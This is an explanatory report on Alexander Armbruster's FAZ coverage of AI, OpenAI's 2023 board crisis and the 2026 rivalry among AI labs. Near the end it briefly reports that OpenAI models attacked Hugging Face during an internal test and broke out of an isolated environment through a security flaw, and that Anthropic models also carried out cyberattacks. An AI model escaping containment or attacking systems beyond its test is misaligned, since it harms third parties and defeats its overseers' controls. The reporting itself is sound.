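# Alexander Armbruster's reporting on OpenAI, ChatGPT and the competition in language models

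## Who Armbruster is and how he wrote about AI before ChatGPT

Alexander Armbruster is a German journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a national daily newspaper. He began covering the subject well before the American company OpenAI released the chat program ChatGPT in November 2022. The evidence here for how he approached AI in those years comes from the preface, table of contents and opening chapter of one book, *Künstliche Intelligenz für jedermann* ("Artificial Intelligence for Everyone"; Armbruster, 2018). The book collects pieces that grew out of an FAZ series begun in summer 2017. He edited it and signed the preface together with his team of authors. The opening chapter has no byline, so this report attributes its opinions to the book rather than to him.

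### The newspaper and some terms

The FAZ was founded in 1949 and is based in Frankfurt. *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a profile of the paper, describes it as liberal-conservative and puts its circulation at about 170,000 copies a day in 2024. Four publishers, who are journalists and not owners, run it jointly. The paper's front page of 28 March 2026 listed them as Gerald Braunberger, Jürgen Kaube, Carsten Knop and Berthold Kohler (Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, 2026).

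The business desk of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung has a history of taking sides on economic policy. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, the desk became an important champion of the social market economy, the West German combination of free competition with a welfare state. Ludwig Erhard, the minister most associated with that policy, wrote for it regularly, as did the economists Wilhelm Röpke and Friedrich August von Hayek. This history doesn't establish what any one journalist there thinks about a technology company. In a book for its 75th anniversary, the newspaper describes its newsroom as decentralised, with separate desks, and many people contribute to its AI coverage. Peter Buxmann and Holger Schmidt, for example, host its AI podcast, according to TU Darmstadt's *FAZ Podcast Künstliche Intelligenz*.

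German newspapers keep news reports apart from comments. A report sets out what happened and what the people involved say about it. A comment (*Kommentar*) is a signed opinion piece whose writer is expected to take a position. Holger Steltzner, then one of the FAZ's publishers, defended comments in an interview for Deutsche Telekom's *Digital journalism*, saying that readers want positions as well as neutral information, sometimes to quarrel with them and sometimes to find their own view confirmed. The difference matters when judging how a journalist treats a company, because the writer of a comment can say outright that a chief executive has a financial motive, while in a report the same judgment may show only in the choice of facts and of people to quote. The 2018 book explains a field to beginners, with opinions mixed in, so it is neither a report nor a comment.

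A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the beginning of a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. After further training on examples of good answers, such a program can answer questions and write. ChatGPT lets people talk to one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. OpenAI says its purpose is to build AGI safely.

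### A beginner's book

The FAZ's own book imprint published Armbruster's book, whose subtitle translates as "How we benefit from clever computers". The preface promises an introduction without the mathematics, with self-contained chapters and particular attention to Germany. Armbruster and his team begin with the science-fiction author William Gibson's line that the future is already here but unevenly distributed. They apply it to AI, arguing that no new technology overturns everything at once. Machines have long been stronger than people, but Armbruster and his team see it as new that they increasingly outdo human brains too, though each only in its own special area.

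The questions for the book come next: what opportunities the technology offers, what dangers lie dormant in it, who the clever minds are, and who earns money from it. The last is a business journalist's question, and it notably appears in the same short list as the dangers. The list appeared under Armbruster's name in 2018, when the public argument about AI was mostly about self-driving cars, jobs and robots.

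According to the table of contents, the part on companies and their ideas is the longest of the four, at about sixty pages, while the part on visions, dangers and the distant future has about thirty. A chapter on whether AI needs rules takes up three pages near the front, directly before one on whether robots will take over the world. The preface describes the final part as a speculative look at the more distant future, but some of its contents don't fit that description. One chapter is titled "Opaque intelligences", and the difficulty of seeing why a neural network gives a particular answer was already a practical problem in 2018.

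The book's contents list four interviews. Google's chief executive opens the part on companies. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook (now Meta), follows with an appeal to make computer science a compulsory school subject. A veteran of AI at IBM predicts that computers will soon be able to do more than people teach them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), closes the part on dangers under the hopeful headline that humanity can flourish as never before, and only a short afterword follows him. A headline is thin evidence of what a person said over four pages, but the selection of interviewees leans towards the industry, since three of the four worked for companies with AI to sell or to use.

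The same is true of the motto. A longer statement by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, appears before the preface, next to a line from Einstein about preferring the future to the past. Pichai says he would worry if people believed that AI will not happen or will not progress. He says this has nothing to do with Google or any other single company, because technology moves on by itself, and that society must prepare, use the advantages, limit the disadvantages and act ethically.

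This is partly right, since so many firms and universities were at work that none could have halted the field by stopping. But if progress comes whatever Google does, Google no longer has to consider how fast it should build, and everyone else has to do the preparing. The head of a company investing heavily in AI has a commercial reason to see it that way. Armbruster prints the statement in his book without answering it. It is the closest thing in these opening pages to the message later familiar from OpenAI, in which a company leader presents the technology as unstoppable and asks for it to be handled responsibly.

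### The opening chapter

The first chapter, "A crash course in artificial intelligence", is nine pages long and opens with the hopes that computers will understand speech, drive cars, diagnose complicated diseases, save the environment and make everyone richer. The writers remark that these hopes at times resemble a quasi-religious expectation of salvation, but they also warn against underestimating what AI can do in the near future. They cite Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had helped to build Google's AI research group, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Ng thinks it will probably be possible to automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Bezos sees no institution on the planet that AI could not improve. The writers mock the hopes of salvation in their own voice, but rely on people with a stake in AI to argue for taking it seriously. Bezos's claim is hardly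 more modest than the hopes they mock, yet they don't question it and only explain that he means every company, every public authority and in effect every household.

The list of spenders that follows includes Alphabet (Google's parent company), Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, the Chinese internet companies Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, the German supplier Bosch, and carmakers, hedge funds, banks and insurers in general. Some of them, the writers report, spend billions and recruit the best talent from the leading university departments. OpenAI is not on the list, although it had existed since 2015. The omission was understandable at the time, because OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory without a well-known product, and a business desk asking who was spending the most would naturally have looked elsewhere.

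Later in the chapter, the writers cite this spending as evidence that people rate the potential of AI as huge. Well-known companies, they argue, put money into the technology, compete desperately for specialists and retrain their staff. Google, for example, runs internal courses for thousands of employees. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, does research for Google, and his former co-worker LeCun for Facebook, while Yoshua Bengio in Montreal advises Microsoft. The writers carefully claim only that companies believe in the potential, but a reader could easily take that belief for proof. The chapter itself gives a reason not to, since it describes several earlier booms that ended in disappointment, the so-called AI winters, when researchers' overoptimistic announcements had, in the book's phrase, a miserable rendezvous with reality.

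The writers are most sceptical about the field's name. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, first used the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, when he wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation asking it to fund a conference. He got the money, and the conference, held in the summer of 1956, is regarded as the birth of the discipline. The chapter calls the term an extremely successful marketing coup and quotes the American entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan in support. Kaplan thinks that if McCarthy had picked a duller term, one that did not suggest a challenge to human dominance, people would see progress in the field as what it is, the continuing advance of automation.

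This is a real analysis of motives, because it connects a grand description of a technology to a request for funding and considers how the same facts would look under a plainer name. But it concerns an academic from sixty years earlier. Armbruster's volume does not apply the same test to the companies of 2018, and mostly repeats their descriptions of their own work.

Two examples show this. The first is an experiment that Ng and colleagues ran in 2011 and 2012 at Google Brain, the company's newly created AI group. They connected 16,000 processors and had a program evaluate ten million YouTube videos over several days. The program learned to distinguish pictures of cats from other pictures, although nobody had labelled them during training. The chapter uses this to explain machine learning well. Instead of relying on knowledge that programmers write in by hand, the computer forms its own distinctions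 from data, in a software structure loosely modelled on the brain. However, the chapter cites only Jeff Dean, who led the project with Ng, on what the result means. He said that the program had basically invented the concept of a cat. That is a strong claim about a program that sorts images, and a researcher from outside Google might have described the result more soberly.

The second example is medical. The writers state that IBM's computer Watson, already famous for beating human contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy*, helps to treat cancer. They cite a test that IBM ran with the New York Genome Center, in which Watson needed ten minutes to analyse the genome of a 76-year-old man with a life-threatening brain tumour and propose a therapy. They report Watson's speed but not whether the proposal was good or helped the patient, and IBM was helping to test its own machine.

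The writers are more guarded about the future. They decline to predict when the first car will drive entirely by itself, or when a computer will have enough common sense that a discussion with it is little or no different from one with a person. They add that it seems fairly certain both will happen. To warn against confident statements, they quote the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that computer technology seemed to have reached its limits, but that such remarks tend to sound rather silly five years later. To show how much common sense involves, they quote Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, on the vast number of rules and exceptions that people learn over a lifetime.

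This forecast has aged well. ChatGPT appeared four years later, and in March 2026 *F.A.Z. Digitalwirtschaft*, a podcast by the editors of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, introduced an episode with the remark that for many people AI now means being able to consult a large language model in every situation. In May 2026 an article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2026) recalled that people had only recently felt superior as they watched such models fail at the simplest tasks, and noted that the models now write computer programs on their own.

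The route was harder to foresee. The chapter mentions one company working on common sense, Facebook. Language comes up as speech recognition and translation, including Google's use of LSTM. The German-speaking researchers Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had devised this type of neural network for sequences, such as sentences, in the 1990s. Programs that write get two pages near the end of the book, where a chapter among the visions and dangers covers an AI that continues *Game of Thrones*.

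The chapter covers machines superior to humans in every respect briefly and rather dismissively. It lists some alarming book titles, including *Superintelligence*, and quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who expected computers to overtake people within a hundred years and thought this might be the last great event in human history. The writers respond that, for the moment, the discussion is mainly good for thinking up scary films and novels. They agree with the computer scientist William Press, who told an audience that a debate about robots taking over the world would have sent them home more frightened but knowing about as much as before. The book discusses the subject only in scattered passages and in the interview with Tegmark, whose treatment of it they call very constructive.

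Press had a fair point in 2018, since no such machine existed and the writers limit their verdict to the present. But their second answer misses Hawking's worry. Drawing on the theologian Linus Hauser, they suggest that the fear may come from an irritation people feel about themselves, and reply that nobody is jealous of a car for being faster or of a crane for being stronger. That reply addresses wounded pride, but Hawking was afraid of what a more intelligent machine might do, and the comparison with a crane doesn't address this because a crane does nothing without its operator.

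The prominent warnings in the opening chapter of Armbruster's book come from Hawking, a physicist, and Yuval Noah Harari, a historian, neither of whom was selling AI. The hopes come largely from companies and the fears from people outside them, so the writers could discuss the fears without asking who might profit from spreading them. OpenAI's leaders later sold the technology while warning about it, but the chapter has no example of a company in that position.

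The chapter gives more weight to the questions raised by foreseeable uses of AI: which jobs will disappear and which will arise, or who is liable when a self-driving car causes damage. It ends this discussion with Wolfgang Wahlster, the president of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who advises against panicking in advance. He says AI will strongly support human work but not completely replace it, and that old occupations will vanish and new ones appear, as in every technical revolution. The writers, who refused to predict when a machine would have common sense, accept this forecast about work without asking whether it would hold if such a machine arrived.

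## OpenAI from the launch of ChatGPT to Altman's dismissal and return

Armbruster's 2018 book did not include OpenAI in its list of big spenders. By 2023, OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world. That November, its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days. No article by Armbruster on ChatGPT's launch or Altman's dismissal was available, so the following account does not attribute any view of either event to him.

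### The launch of ChatGPT

Altman announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 in a tweet with a link where anyone could sign up and use it for free. Fortune reported that early users included a software executive who had it debug his code, a food blogger who got a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, and an engineer who asked for a script for a *Seinfeld* episode.

OpenAI had been selling software developers access to large language models since 2020, before it launched ChatGPT. To make ChatGPT, it trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series on example conversations and had people rank several answers to the same question from best to worst. It then trained a second model to predict these rankings, and used the second model's scores to train the first to give answers people preferred. The resulting model was much easier to use but not reliably truthful, since people may well rank a wrong answer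 higher because it is well written.

ChatGPT attracted a million users in five days, according to The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* (2023). It soon had 100 million, far outpacing Instagram's early growth, as the German research centre L3S noted in its magazine article *ChatGPT* (2023). On 21 April 2023, within five months of the launch, the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment published Albrecht's *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023), a background paper for members of parliament on how such models work and their possible uses and effects.

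### A charity with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit intended to open up AI research. Its early backers included the well-known Silicon Valley investors Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman. AI research needs enormous computing power, and therefore enormous sums of money, which was a problem for the nonprofit. The Columbia Journalism Review traces both Altman's search for large investors and OpenAI's awkward corporate structure to this need.

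In 2019, shortly after becoming chief executive, Altman created a commercial arm of OpenAI that could take money from investors but was governed by the nonprofit parent. OpenAI capped investors' returns, initially at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the main investor. It put in another $10 billion in early 2023, bringing its total to about $13 billion, and The Economist reported that Microsoft wanted to build abilities like ChatGPT's into much of its software. Microsoft therefore had a strong interest in OpenAI releasing new products quickly, but OpenAI's directors had no duty to maximise Microsoft's profit.

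Altman deliberately held no shares in OpenAI, which was unusual for a chief executive. Two days after his dismissal, Fortune (2023) explained that this lessened his influence with the board. He often pointed out that the directors could fire him. His lack of shares supported OpenAI's claim to put its mission before money. It ruled out the simplest financial motive, personal gain from a rising share price, but a chief executive without shares can still want his company to grow faster than its rivals and need investors to pay for that growth.

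In May 2023 Altman also asked for regulation, telling a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI models. Critics cited by the Columbia Journalism Review saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which governments adopt rules designed by the industry and so cement the position of a few large companies. The criticism is plausible, since a licence costs a rich company relatively little and may keep a small one out. It doesn't show that Altman's warnings were insincere, because he could believe that the technology was dangerous and also benefit from the rules he proposed.

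### Five days in November 2023

Six people sat on the nonprofit board in the autumn of 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The others were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

On Thursday 16 November, Altman spoke about AI's potential at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in San Francisco. That night, according to *Sam Altman* (2026), an online profile, Sutskever texted him asking to talk at noon the next day. Altman joined a video call and found the whole board there except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Microsoft learned of the decision one minute before the public.

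The board gave one reason for Altman's dismissal in its public statement, quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023). After a review, it had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities. It gave no example. It also announced that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but stay at the company. The Verge's *The blip* (2026) reports Brockman's later testimony that he learned this in an eight-minute call and was given no reason. He resigned the same day and began planning a new company with Altman and several colleagues who had also quit.

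The directors had the legal power to do all this. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that even Microsoft, which had billions of dollars in OpenAI, could not tell it what to do. But the investors could put pressure on the directors. Some considered suing them, and Altman told investors that he would want a new board and a different governance structure if he came back. On Monday 20 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman was joining Microsoft. Later that day he suggested he was also open to Altman returning to OpenAI.

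Nadella's offer gave OpenAI's staff an alternative employer, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in it. If the employees had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff, and Microsoft would have employed the people who built the technology it already had extensive rights to use.

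In the early hours of 22 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Gordon (2023) reported that the new board would include Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. A week later, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, relayed reports that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would have a seat on the enlarged board.

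The nonprofit formally remained in charge and the investors gained no votes, but the directors had used their most important power and had to reverse the decision within five days. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, testified in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to The Verge's *Zilis said that the fallout from Altman's 2023 ouster changed her view* (2026), she recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Musk's side had an interest in that reading, and it goes too far, since Microsoft had been unable to prevent the dismissal. However, Microsoft could offer Altman and the entire staff an alternative, which was enough to get the dismissal reversed.

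### Explanations for the dismissal

The first explanation to spread was a dispute over safety and speed. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023), published in the Washington Post the next day, reported that Altman had been pushing OpenAI to become the leading business in AI, and that some employees saw this as a betrayal of its mission. Bloomberg reported that he and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to commercialise potentially dangerous abilities and how to protect the public. OpenAI's charter, which says that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", made this explanation more persuasive. Fortune (2023) observed on 20 November that a board that thought Altman was putting money ahead of safety might therefore have been doing its job by removing him, but called this a theory and said that the exact reasons were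 unclear.

Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive, told employees in a memo that the decision to dismiss Altman had nothing to do with the company's financial, business, security or privacy practices, and described a communication problem between Altman and the board, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ousts CEO Sam Altman, Greg Brockman quits* (2023). Emmett Shear, the newly appointed interim chief executive, denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the reason, as Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*. Another account was that staff had warned the directors in a letter about a breakthrough in the company's research. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal, according to Patel and Heath's running coverage.

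Each of these denials is weak evidence on its own, because Lightcap was trying to keep the company together, Shear was new to it, and The Verge's source was anonymous. Together, though, they should have made a newspaper cautious. A journalist writing that week could report the dispute about speed as background and a lack of candour as the board's stated reason. There was not yet good evidence that Altman had lost his job because OpenAI's technology was too dangerous.

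After his return, Altman didn't explain why OpenAI had dismissed him. He told The Verge that he wanted to let a review finish first, according to BGR's *Sam Altman Won't Explain Why OpenAI Fired Him*.

Later reporting supports a breakdown of trust much more strongly. One source of conflict was *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner had written with colleagues. It criticised the hype ChatGPT had caused and a possible "race to the bottom" in AI safety, and praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic for initially holding back its chatbot, Claude. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker, based on a source familiar with the events, that Altman had played directors off against each other to force Toner off the board.

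Toner's seat probably mattered so much because the board was small. Without her, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have outnumbered McCauley and D'Angelo by three to two and could have chosen new directors to Altman's liking. This depended on Sutskever's loyalty, but he sided with the three outside directors, and four votes out of six were enough to remove Altman. If this inference from the numbers is right, it also helps to explain why the directors acted suddenly and in secret, since waiting might have cost them their majority.

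*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an extract from a 2025 book about Altman by Keach Hagey, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. The extract gives more detail on how the directors came to distrust him. Altman told the board that three new features of GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT, had passed a joint safety review with Microsoft, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found that only one had. Hagey also reports that the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI called this a temporary arrangement and ended it in 2024. Because the directors were relying on Altman's lack of financial interest in OpenAI, they could reasonably have expected to know that he owned the fund, whatever he stood to gain from it.

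Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave the fullest account of the accusations in an investigation published in the New Yorker in April 2026. According to a summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of internal messages, personnel documents and explanations in the autumn of 2023 and sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages. He alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about internal safety procedures. The first item on a list of Altman's habits was "Lying". Toner and McCauley saw the memos as confirming concerns they already had.

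One weakness of the evidence is that the directors heard only one side. Toner's testimony in the Musk case, which Lopatto (2026) covered for The Verge, showed that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to answer the accusations, and that the board didn't look at their personnel files. The seventy pages came from a colleague who wanted Altman removed, so they amount to a serious accusation rather than a finding. Readers have differed over how much they prove. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, summed up the investigation's verdict on Altman as "No trust".

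The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the affair, reached a milder conclusion. In March 2024 OpenAI said the firm had found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to OpenAI, the firm also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Even so, the review's central finding agrees with the reporting by Hagey and by Farrow and Marantz, who had no such interest.

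The board's original sentence has held up better than most of the early commentary, but trust and safety are harder to separate than Shear's denial implies. If Altman gave the board wrong information about a safety review, the directors had reason both to distrust him and to doubt that they could oversee the safety of OpenAI's products. They could have had that doubt without objecting to any particular product. The early reports were right that safety mattered to the directors, but they had little basis for saying that a disagreement over a dangerous technology caused the dismissal.

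The clash between charity and business explains how the directors behaved after losing confidence in Altman better than why they lost it, since the managers of an ordinary company can also mislead its board. Toner testified that during the crisis the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Their duty to humanity allowed them to at least consider merging with a competitor in the middle of such a crisis, which directors working for shareholders would have had great trouble defending. The same duty may have led them to underestimate the investors and employees, whom they had not consulted and whose money and work the nonprofit could not replace.

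### OpenAI's legal form after 2023

Altman's return did not resolve the disagreement about safety. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led a team working on how to control future, more powerful AI, both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, described a conflict that was supposed to have healed in the six months since the dismissal. OpenAI was by then worth about $80 billion.

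In December 2024 OpenAI proposed changing the structure that had made the dismissal possible. Its commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit would no longer control it. After former employees and others objected, and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The new structure removed the cap on investors' returns, but the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

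## The competition among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, at about the time it lost its clear lead over its competitors. None of Armbruster's articles, comments or podcast appearances on this rivalry were available, so none of the judgements below are his. The closest comparison is an August 2026 comment by his FAZ colleague Roland Lindner. Journalists at other German outlets also asked that year whether AI companies mean their warnings or profit from them.

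### Who was ahead, and why it mattered

Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026) reported that the lead had changed hands twice within months. OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025 because ChatGPT had been first. Google then released Gemini models that outperformed OpenAI's. It also took consumers from OpenAI and impressed investors with its large cash reserves. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers.

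Meta had a harder time. In mid-2025 *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, described an apparent "five alarm fire" at the company after it released its Llama 4 model. Ramzanali and Wheeler's *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) named only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of the models that other firms build their products on. But *The Warring States Period*, a forum post written for investors, again counts Meta among five credible American competitors because of its new model, Muse Spark 1.1. The fifth is SpaceX, with its Grok models.

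A company can lead among consumers but trail among businesses, and investors have their own ranking. In July 2026, an advertising supplement on the newspaper's AI conference (FAZ, 2026) put OpenAI's value at just over $850 billion and Anthropic's at almost $1 trillion. Mistral, the French company on which many Europeans pin their hopes, was worth about $14 billion. These valuations reflect what investors expect the companies to earn and are weak evidence of whose model is best today.

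The same supplement contains an interview with Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German government's council of economic advisers. She considers computing power the first requirement for competing, and says Europe has 5 per cent of the world's computing capacity but 20 per cent of its economic output. She also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI say they no longer program their AI by hand and use AI to develop the next generation. If so, a lead can grow by itself, because the company with the best model also has the best tool for building the next one. Schnitzer concludes that Europe must secure access to the most advanced models by contract while it builds its own capacity.

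When the lead changes within months, a company that stops work for a few months to put a safety measure in place may lose it, and if AI speeds up AI research, the company may not get it back. This makes any voluntary delay risky for a company, and it also gives every company an excuse for not delaying.

### What each company gains from a warning

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to closed models, which run on computers the developer controls. Former OpenAI employees, among them Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 and made safety its stated purpose. Safety therefore helps distinguish Anthropic's product from the others, and warnings about dangerous AI also advertise the company that promises to be careful. That promise can backfire, because a lapse damages Anthropic's reputation more than it would damage that of a company that had promised less.

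OpenAI has a similar interest, though it has lately described its purpose differently. *OpenAI redefines its mission*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, covered a paper in which the company commits to preventing a concentration of power. OpenAI is one of the most powerful firms in the industry, and heise online noted that the commitment could also be a response to political pressure and looming regulation.

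Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it alongside search results, so it can pay for AI out of existing profits and has less need to persuade investors that the technology will change everything. Frightening users would not help it sell advertising, so it has a reason to present AI as a dependable improvement to products people already use. Pichai said in the 2018 book that progress would come whatever any single company did, which suited this position.

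Meta also makes most of its money from advertising. It let other developers download and modify its Llama models, which helped to spread its technology and put pressure on competitors that charge for theirs. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't take it back or see what they do with it. Strict rules for powerful models would therefore affect this approach most. That gave Meta a commercial reason to consider the warnings exaggerated, so its reassurances deserve as much suspicion as other companies' warnings. Muse Spark belongs to a newer model family, and the terms for Llama don't automatically apply to it.

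Lindner (2026), in *America's AI Dilemma*, applies this suspicion to both sides of the argument about open and closed models. Supporters of open models say that openness lets many experts look for weaknesses, while opponents reply that it lets attackers look too. Lindner finds both views reasonable, so he wants readers to look for the economic interests behind companies' professed principles. OpenAI and Anthropic have obvious incentives to promote closed systems. He finds the motives of Nvidia and Microsoft more complicated, since both had joined a coalition for open models but also have close partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. He presumes that they care more about having as many AI developers and users as possible. This would make particular sense for Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone. Lindner names Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI as the main developers of leading open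 models and doesn't mention Meta, which suggests how far Meta had dropped out of that debate.

His best example is an attack by OpenAI's models, during an internal test, on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. When Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed AI systems, they misclassified it as the attacker and blocked its requests, so it turned to an open Chinese model. A safeguard that a closed developer can cite as proof of responsibility had kept the victim from getting help from these systems. But one case doesn't settle whether open or closed models are safer, since an attacker could have downloaded the same Chinese model.

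Controlling access can also help a model builder's business more directly. Ramzanali and Wheeler point out that the large model builders develop, buy and invest in applications, and so compete with the start-ups that pay them for access. They want a rule against unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. A builder that cuts off a customer for safety reasons may be right to do so, but the customer cannot easily tell whether the builder is also trying to get rid of a competitor.

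### Four German views of the motives

Lindner attributes mixed motives to the companies but doesn't accuse them of lying. Simone Schmollack (2026) goes further in *Panikmache der KI-Firmen*, an opinion piece for the left-wing Berlin daily taz, and argues that technology bosses' warnings of human extinction are probably more a marketing strategy than a sign of real danger. This argument has some merit, because a product that might destroy humanity must also be extremely capable, and a buyer or investor may mainly notice the capability.

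As a general explanation, though, it is too simple. Warnings also invite governments to restrict the product, which few marketing departments would want. Nor does the danger depend on the speaker's motive, since a company may exaggerate a real danger for profit and a sincere person may be wrong.

In his taz article *Anthropos, Ethos, Pathos*, Leon Holly (2026) says that Anthropic presents itself as the conscience of the industry, but that its business dealings show how far its practice is from its claims. He begins at the Vatican in late May 2026, where Pope Leo presented an encyclical on the dangers of AI and said that AI must be "disarmed". Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on making neural networks understandable to people, appeared on stage with him. Few companies could buy such publicity, but it doesn't make Olah's research any less serious, and a company sincerely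 concerned about AI would also have accepted the invitation.

In *Die KI-Riesen stecken in einem gefährlichen Teufelskreis*, written for the news channel n-tv, Hannes Vogel (2026) sees Anthropic, OpenAI and the others in a race that sacrifices everyone's safety, although many of the people involved have the best of intentions. This is more convincing than Schmollack's account because it explains why the same executives warn about the technology and keep building it. Each can believe that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. But it also excuses them rather easily, since they chose to enter the race and can still decide how careful to be.

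Vogel wrote on 13 September that nothing was changing despite the appeals. On the same day, taz's *US-Techbosse pochen auf langsamere Entwicklung* (2026) reported first steps by AI executives towards a slowdown after several incidents. Schmollack's comment appeared in taz a day later. The companies' actions in 2026 give some support to each of these views.

### Mythos and the proposal for a pause

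In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The company therefore lost sales to everyone else. According to Lindner, the announcement apparently alerted the American government to the risks, and it temporarily imposed export controls on the model. If Anthropic had meant the warning purely as advertising, it would have backfired badly at that point, although Mythos also brought the company a great deal of attention.

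In a June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI checked whether the warning was true. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Lindner, like much of the public discussion, stresses Mythos's skill at finding flaws, the less certain of the two. On this evidence, Anthropic had a sound reason for caution, but the popular version of its claim was somewhat too strong.

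In early June, Anthropic called for a worldwide pause in developing more powerful AI. Sales Prado (2026), in *Anthropic fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von künstlicher Intelligenz*, reported for the weekly Die Zeit that the company considered a slowdown "desirable" so that society and alignment research could keep pace with the technology. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. The proposal depended on the other leading companies also slowing down or stopping, and on their keeping to the rules.

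Anthropic itself didn't stop. On 9 June, four days after Sales Prado's article, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its announcement described safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The proposal's condition that everyone stop together partly explains this apparent hypocrisy, since a company that paused alone would lose customers quickly and its competitors would build the same models anyway. A sincere company would therefore insist on the condition, but so would an insincere one, because it would give up nothing until the others agreed. We can therefore infer very little about Anthropic's motives from its call for a pause.

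A joint pause would have preserved the companies' market positions while Anthropic led among business customers. But proposing one could also have hurt Anthropic's planned public share offering, since investors don't usually pay more for a company that wants to halt its own progress. The proposal did not specify who would check that everyone had stopped, which models would count as too powerful, or how Chinese developers would be persuaded to join.

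### Accidents, a halt and a shelved model

By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had accidentally carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Lindner calls Anthropic's case plain sloppiness, because the company had failed to block the tested models' internet access as planned. OpenAI had kept its models in an isolated environment, but they broke out through a security flaw. Lindner considers OpenAI's case closer to the nightmare of an AI out of control, and thinks both companies have to answer questions about negligence.

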